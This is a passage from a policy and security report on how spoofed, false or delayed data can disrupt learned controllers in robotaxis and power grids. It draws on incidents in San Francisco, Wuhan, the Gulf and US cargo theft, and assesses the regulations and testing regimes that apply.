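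The disruption also grows faster than the number of cars that stop. A company can plan its remote assistance for occasional, independent problems, but during a blackout, cars with the same software meet the same difficulty in the same district, so their requests arrive together. Smith noticed in images of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste time, because a car stuck behind another stopped car can't move even with permission to proceed. Smith speculates that poor management of the queue may have made the delays worse than the shortage of assistants alone would have.

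This fallback gives an attacker an easier goal than those in most of the vehicle experiments. Confusing a car's sensors or cutting its connection may be enough to make it stop, and an attacker who did this to many cars at once could block a district. The disruption in San Francisco is evidence of the harm such an attack might do, although its cause was a power failure.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. This should help in another power failure, but it also makes the cars rely on one more message from the company, and a false or outdated one could affect every car in the area. The cars would still need to check the message against what their cameras show.

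A better fallback would have several stages. A car that loses its connection could finish crossing the junction, continue slowly to a place where it can park, and stop in the lane only if it can do neither. The software would then have to drive more skillfully when it is least certain, which is probably why developers began with the simpler rule.

### Wuhan: a fleet stops on busy roads

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had stopped in the middle of roads. A traffic officer cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* put the number of cars at 100 or more. Police said the preliminary cause was a system failure and reported no injuries.

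Passengers saw a warning on a screen and often could not get help. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes a man whose car stopped on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides. His calls for help kept cutting off. After almost two hours the car drove itself to the edge of the road, but he stayed inside because he did not know where he could safely walk.

Several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars, according to Chinese-language reports. A driver travelling at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 69 metres to stop. A stationary car in a fast lane is dangerous if the driver first sees it from closer than that, for example when the vehicle in front changes lane.

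Reports disagree about the cause:

- NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, relaying Nikkei Asia and Reuters, describes a preliminary official finding that Baidu engineers had ordered moving cars to stop where they were in order to collect data. The finding ruled out outside interference.
- 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) blames a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's central computers, which triggered the rule to stop in place.

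The first account refers to an investigation, but only secondhand. The second fits what customer service told passengers, that there was a network problem, although the phone staff may not have known the cause. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not publicly explained the failure.

The two accounts imply different remedies, though neither involves an attacker or a deceived model. If engineers sent the command, a digital signature would not have helped, because the command was genuine. The cars would have needed a rule against stopping in a live lane for routine purposes, and the central system would have needed a limit on how many cars one command can reach. If the connection failed, the cars needed a way to reach a safe place without it. Under either account, a single fault in a central service stopped cars across the city, so an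 attacker who controlled that service could probably have done the same.

Chinese authorities stopped issuing new permits for self-driving cars after the Baidu outage, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, though Reuters could not immediately confirm the report. The authorisations were in force again by July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). In August, people in some outlying districts of Wuhan could again order a robotaxi.

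### The Gulf: robotaxis amid satellite interference

The war with Iran in 2026 brought widespread jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation to the Gulf. The National reported that phones and other devices in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and neighbouring countries showed wrong locations. During this disruption, on 13 March, Autogo began commercial robotaxi service on Yas Island in Abu Dhabi.

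Here, false satellite data was present in the same place as vehicles that almost certainly use trained perception models. Autogo's parent company, K2, says its cars constantly compare satellite positions with camera and LiDAR data, and that if the satellite position looks wrong, the car discards it and relies on the other sensors. K2 also says safety has not been in question.

That is the operator's claim, and The National supports it only with a reporter's ride in one car, during which the safety officer on board never touched the steering wheel. The article does not mention whether the satellite signal was false during the ride, so the car may not have had a false signal to reject.

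The claim is plausible for crude interference, such as a false signal that suddenly puts the car several kilometres away. A slow drift like the one in the FusionRipper simulations is harder for a car to handle, but regional interference is unlikely to be tailored to one car in this way. Safe driving in the Gulf would therefore show that the cars tolerate regional interference, but not how they respond to an attacker who follows them.

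The cars' own records could provide independent evidence. An outside investigator would need to know when the satellite signal was false, how far each car's estimated position then moved from its true one, and how often a safety officer or the control centre intervened. The control centre can see each car's decisions and override them, so a trip without an accident does not prove that the car's software handled the false signal without help.

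### Cargo thieves and false positions

Criminals in the United States have also used false location data for profit. Thieves have stolen more than $100 million of equipment bound for data centres since June 2026, according to an NBC News investigation summarised in IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*. In one case, a car struck the vehicle escorting a trailer carrying about $10 million of server parts from California to Texas, and the trailer disappeared. The company was tracking the shipment through an app, but someone had apparently falsified the coordinates.

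The false coordinates misled people watching a map, and no learned controller was involved. The reports do not explain how the thieves falsified the coordinates. They may have sent a counterfeit satellite signal to the tracker, which would be sensor spoofing, or altered the position in the app or in an account they had hacked, which would be false data injection. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the thieves had broken into freight companies' accounts in other ways. The case is good evidence that criminals falsify positions, but weaker evidence that they transmit false satellite signals.

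Other evidence suggests that satellite interference is part of cargo crime. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks* (2026), criminal cases helped prompt Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, to study the problem and build a portable spoofing detector. Austin Albright, who leads the work, plans to measure how common spoofing is in trucking, so there is no reliable baseline yet.

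In 2020 the Mexican government estimated that thieves used some kind of satellite interference device in 85 per cent of cargo thefts, according to RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026). RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, knows of no comparable figure for the United States. The Mexican figure probably reflects jamming more than spoofing, since an earlier RNTF headline on the subject refers to jammers.

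These thefts show a motive for spoofing, which laboratory studies usually take for granted. When a lorry has a driver, a false position hides the vehicle after someone has stolen it. It might also change where a driverless lorry goes, if the lorry's software relied enough on the satellite signal.

### What incident reports can miss

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an attacker deceiving a learned controller in service. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because operators can mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. When the turbine stopped at the smaller Polish plant, contractors were doing maintenance, and staff at first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. They told CERT Polska about the interruption only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day; otherwise, the plant might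 have recorded the interruption as a contractor's error.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. The plant's staff reasonably reset its controllers to restart the turbine, but this erased the logs. The attackers had wrecked the device they entered through, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to reconstruct their route from records held elsewhere.

Companies have commercial reasons to disclose little about incidents. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo said at a January hearing that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". It published the number of stops three weeks later but maintained its general claim that such data is confidential. San Francisco still does not know where the cars stopped or for how long. Victims of cargo theft often keep quiet because they fear higher insurance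 premiums or damage to their reputation, according to experts cited in Truck News' *AI demand — and tactics — drive surge in cargo theft*.

Public databases cannot fill these gaps if the original reports lack detail. *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the event as an AI incident because robotaxis are AI systems. On that basis, failures caused by an engineer's command, a lost connection or a deceived perception model would all fall into the same category.

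An attack on a learned controller might be especially hard to recognise afterwards. If a car brakes for a phantom vehicle created by a laser, a log that keeps only detected objects will show a vehicle in the road. To establish that the road was empty, an investigator would need the raw sensor data, accurate timestamps and a separate record of the scene, such as footage from another car's camera.

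## What operators have deployed and what rules require

The harm from false or late data depends partly on how much authority an operator has given the learned model. Grid operators' documents mostly describe models that forecast or advise, while robotaxi companies let learned models drive with no human driver on board. Regulators in both fields tell companies to manage cyber risks, but none of the main rules sets a standard test for spoofed or delayed inputs.

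### Forecasts and advice in grid control rooms

ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and decision-support software that can recommend actions to control-room staff in real time in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). PJM, which coordinates the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, was cautious in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It listed five needs that a company must meet to deploy AI and keep it working, and expected the benefits to take time.

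In 2024, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory reliability standards, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. The paper treats AI mainly as support for operators. As a white paper, it places no obligations on utilities.

Projects announced in 2026 also use AI mainly to advise people. Air Space Intelligence (2026) is supplying National Grid, a utility, with software that recommends where to connect small generators, how to prepare for extreme weather and how to map outages. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI aids for operators in its control room, according to AzoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, and one of its researchers says the aim is to augment human oversight. The US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects in July, several of them on grids.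 The examples in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* mostly concern planning, such as cutting studies of new data-centre connections from months to minutes. One award, for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution grids, may go further, since agentic software usually takes actions as well as recommending them.

Using AI only to advise staff limits the danger from false data but does not remove it. If demand will be 70,000 MW and a corrupted forecast is 2 per cent too low, staff will plan for 1,400 MW too little generation. But they have hours to notice the error, and they hold reserves for ordinary forecasting errors.

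Poor record-keeping is one reason utilities have not given the models more authority. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. An expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what data an AI system had read, what it did and why. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a growing dependency on it.

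### Learned models that act on the grid

Some trained models work closer to the equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. According to the guidance, some modern local controllers run small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Suppliers are also building grid-frequency prediction models into their devices. A utility may therefore have learned models in its substations that its control-room staff did not choose. For that reason, CISA tells operators to make suppliers disclose AI features, and to keep control themselves over switching those features off.

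Learned models already control some electricity use directly on the customer's side of the meter. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings, and other software that moves electricity use to cheaper hours. In a model of one very cold week in Europe, the heating and cooling software more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent.

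A single building has little effect on a grid, but many buildings may respond to the same price or weather data. If one false signal caused 200,000 of them to cut their demand by 5 kW each, consumption would fall by 1,000 MW. An attacker would have to corrupt a source that all of them use, so the shared source is what needs protection.

RAND also reports thousands of simulations in which no one attacked the grid. As more of the grid's operators used AI, overall performance began to decline because operators without it struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves. False data could cause similar surprises, though the simulations did not test that.

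The best-known attempt to put reinforcement learning into a transmission control room took place in Jiangsu, China. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) describes a system from a US research arm of the Chinese grid company State Grid that used phasor measurements and reinforcement learning to control voltage. The developers later reported installing a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company, where it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes and calculated its actions in under a second.

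The developers' published results came largely from calculations on snapshots of the real grid. These results are good evidence that the program could handle live data, but weaker evidence that it moved equipment without an operator's approval. Neither the developers nor State Grid appears to have published a later account of the program in routine use, so the outcome of the trial is unclear.

### Authority in a robotaxi

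In a robotaxi, the model acts and people advise, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement in a control room. Waymo says its remote staff answer queries sent by the car's software and suggest what to do, while the software keeps control of the driving. Other companies may divide control differently. Autogo's control centre in Abu Dhabi, for example, can override a car's decisions.

A Waymo car can brake for a false object in its sensor data without human approval. A remote assistant may not learn of the error unless the car asks for help. Advice can also arrive late, as it did during the San Francisco blackout.

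When an operator switches off the model, a power grid can usually return to conventional automation or manual control, and customers may notice nothing. A robotaxi cannot drive without its learned models, so it has to stop. A utility can therefore disable a model on weak suspicion, while a robotaxi company that does the same across its fleet may block a city's roads.

### Authenticated messages

IEC 62351 is a family of international standards that adds security to the protocols grid devices already use. It lets a device check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Links between substations and control centres can use TLS, the encryption that also protects web pages.

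Messages that open circuit breakers are harder to protect, because some of them must arrive within about 3 milliseconds. A small device can take longer than that to compute a digital signature. The standards therefore allow a faster check in which a group of devices shares a secret key. But every device in the group can then produce valid messages, so an intruder who takes over one can impersonate the others.

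Authentication is a strong defence against an attacker who has access only to the network. It cannot help if a reading was already false when the device signed it, or if the attacker controls the device, as happened at the Polish wind farms.

Sequence numbers let a receiver detect missing or repeated messages, but not a delay that holds back every message equally. The receiver needs trustworthy timestamps to detect that kind of delay.

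Many substations also contain equipment that predates these standards. CISA notes that industrial sites often rely on older devices with limited computing power. An operator can place a small security unit in front of an old device to protect messages from that point on, but anyone who reaches the cable between the device and the unit can still alter the readings. Utilities rarely publish which links they have protected, so it is hard to say how much of the grid uses authenticated protocols.

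### Limits on automatic commands

Because authentication leaves these gaps, operators also limit what automatic commands can do. If a program may change a generator's output by at most 1 MW every four seconds, a false reading could still change it by 15 MW in a minute and 150 MW in ten minutes. A second limit, keeping output within 20 MW of the planned level, would stop the change after 80 seconds.

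The operator also needs a limit on the total change in output, because a limit on each generator does not cap the combined effect. If the same false frequency reading moved 50 generators by 20 MW each, the total would be 1,000 MW.

CISA recommends thresholds at which a site switches from AI to a conventional system. A threshold on the model's outputs catches strange behavior but can miss false inputs that lead to an ordinary-looking action, as when the safety filter approved an overloaded line in the three-bus example. CISA also suggests checking the model against other sources, including separate sensors and what staff can see, hear or feel.

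The guidance also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Read strictly, this rules out learned models for frequency control, where commands come too fast for a person to approve each one. Under a looser reading, a person could approve the model's operating limits in advance and the software could issue each command, but the protection would then come from those limits.

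### What the rules demand

The table is current as of autumn 2026. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed on motorways while the driver remains available to take over.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Tests against spoofed or delayed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's critical infrastructure standards | Mandatory for the larger grid facilities in North America | None prescribed; they require security controls and vulnerability assessments |
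| CISA and partners' guidance on AI | Voluntary | Recommends testing for latency and considering adversarial inputs, but sets no test |
| UN Regulation 155, vehicle cybersecurity | Mandatory in the EU and other places that apply it | Requires security tests, but does not fix the attacks or a pass mark |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | In force where countries apply it | Sets driving tests, but leaves cyber-attacks to Regulation 155 |
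| EU AI Act, safety components in electricity supply | High-risk duties postponed to 2 December 2027 | Requires testing, and protection against adversarial inputs where appropriate, but sets no attack test |
| EU AI Act, vehicles | High-risk duties do not apply directly | None |

NERC's standards are the strictest of the grid rules because utilities face fines for breaking them. One standard, CIP-012, requires protection for real-time data sent between control centres. It does not cover readings sent from a substation to a control centre, the route attacked in many false data injection studies. Another, CIP-010, requires regular vulnerability assessments, including active tests of the most important systems. Those tests check computers and networks for weaknesses but do not measure how a controller would respond to a false voltage reading.

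Another NERC standard, for balancing generation and demand, requires control systems to collect the data used to calculate area control error at least every six seconds. This limits how old the data can be when the system works as designed, but the standard doesn't require utilities to assess what would happen if an attacker delayed the data by another six seconds.

CISA's guidance is voluntary but addresses the problem more directly. It warns that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control and tells operators to test new systems for latency. It also recommends adding adversarial inputs to threat models, the lists of attacks a security team plans for. A utility could do all this without testing how its controller responds to false measurements. The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office computing, so an operator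 who wants an established test for industrial equipment has few options.

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and to assess the risks to each vehicle type. Its list of threats includes false satellite navigation messages, false messages between vehicles and interference with sensors. The carmaker must test its protections, and the approval authority checks a sample of them on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks.

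The manufacturer's own risk assessment largely determines what gets tested under Regulation 155, which is the rule's weak point. A company that underestimates LiDAR spoofing may do little to test for it, and the authority might not notice. The regulation also leaves the details confidential, so a buyer can't compare the security of two cars. The United States does not apply Regulation 155, so the regulation does not govern Waymo's American fleet, and federal cybersecurity guidance for carmakers is voluntary.

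The UN's newer draft rules for automated driving systems cover many more kinds of vehicle than Regulation 157. They rely on audits, driving tests, monitoring in service and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A regulator could ask for results from spoofing tests as part of that evidence, but the manufacturer would still choose much of it. The rules were not yet in force in autumn 2026.

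### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and test the system before sale. Article 15 also requires suitable measures against inputs designed to make a model fail, including adversarial perturbations. The Act addresses delayed data only indirectly, through a general duty to withstand errors and faults. Providers in this category can normally assess their own compliance without an outside body.

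It is unclear how many grid controllers the rule covers. The Act's explanatory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A model that shuts down an overheating transformer seems to qualify, but one that chooses the cheapest output for each generator may not, even though false inputs could make it overload a line. The legal definition also covers components whose failure would endanger people or property, which might include the second model. Until regulators or courts settle the question, suppliers have an incentive to describe their products as optimisers rather than safety components.

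Cars fall under separate EU vehicle-approval laws, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly. The European Commission must, however, take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. This arrangement avoids two overlapping approval systems, but it also means that the AI Act does not currently require learned driving systems to be tested against adversarial inputs, even though they act with much less supervision than most grid models.

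### The European Space Agency study of positioning

The European Space Agency commissioned a study of what automated cars need from positioning, navigation and timing. The first stage combined users' needs, safety requirements, regulation and the state of the technology, according to the study's final presentation (ESA, 2026). Inside GNSS reports that the company Acitoflux led the work, screened 331 companies in Europe and Canada, and used expert opinion and examples of automated driving.

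RNTF's *ESA study* (2026) quotes the main conclusion, that the priorities are "availability, robustness, and verification — not accuracy alone". A position normally accurate to 10 centimetres is of little use to a robotaxi that cannot detect when the position is wrong, as in the FusionRipper simulations.

The largest gap the study found was economic deployment, not spoofing, because solutions that work in pilot projects have to become affordable for ordinary vehicles. For instance, Galileo's authenticated messages protect only cars whose receivers can check them.

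The study surveyed technology and opinion and did not attack any cars, so it provides little evidence of how often a false position would cause an accident. Its conclusion is consistent with the position of the German carmakers' association, VDA, which says that limited availability, integrity and resilience, and the lack of any service warranty, restrict satellite positioning in safety-critical uses. VDA was arguing for a new European system of low-orbit satellites, and RNTF campaigns for alternatives to GPS, so both have reasons to emphasise these limits. A second ESA project has similar aims, including mapping the market and its regulation.

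### The case for mandatory tests

The argument for compulsory testing is that even a thorough management process can miss how a system fails. In the 2012 phasor experiment, for example, researchers learned only by running the test that the false time persisted after the spoofing signal stopped. Outsiders rarely have the access to run such tests on products in service. A company that tests voluntarily also pays for the testing, while a competitor that doesn't test can make the same safety claims.

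The time needed for testing is a serious objection, because showing that failures are rare takes many runs. If a car passes 30 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a failure. Running 300 trials for every combination of four kinds of attack, three speeds and five traffic situations would take 18,000 trials, or 3,000 hours at ten minutes each. A software update might require repeating some of them.

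Testers can reduce the number of track trials by running most trials on recorded data or with hardware-in-the-loop, then repeating a sample on a track. This is reasonable as long as the track results can overrule the simulated ones. Tests of traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars gave very different results from those on academic detectors, so simulation alone would be a poor basis for approval.

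Companies also object that detailed results would help attackers. This is a good reason to keep signal settings and unrepaired weaknesses confidential, but a weaker reason to hide that a test took place or what it covered. An independent laboratory could receive the details and publish the kinds of attack it tried, the test conditions and whether the vehicle responded safely. Other researchers still could not check its work, so the regulator would need a second laboratory to repeat some of the tests.

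The hardest problem may be that a product can pass a security test and still be vulnerable. Once a test is fixed, developers can design for it and attackers can try something else. For example, general-purpose attacks missed the main weakness of the emergency controller on the 39-bus grid. A useful test would therefore change from year to year and give testers time to adapt their attacks to the product's defences. It should also measure how the vehicle or grid responds, because a car that detects a false position but leaves its lane while braking has not handled the attack.

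None of these objections applies strongly to delay. A tester can delay genuine data by increasing amounts and record when the controller leaves its safe limits, without a secret attack method or a copy of the trained model. The same equipment can drop messages or give them wrong timestamps. CISA already recommends that operators try new AI systems on test infrastructure, and later with hardware-in-the-loop, before connecting them to live equipment. A regulator could start by requiring late and missing data in those trials, and add spoofed signals as laboratories agree on test methods.
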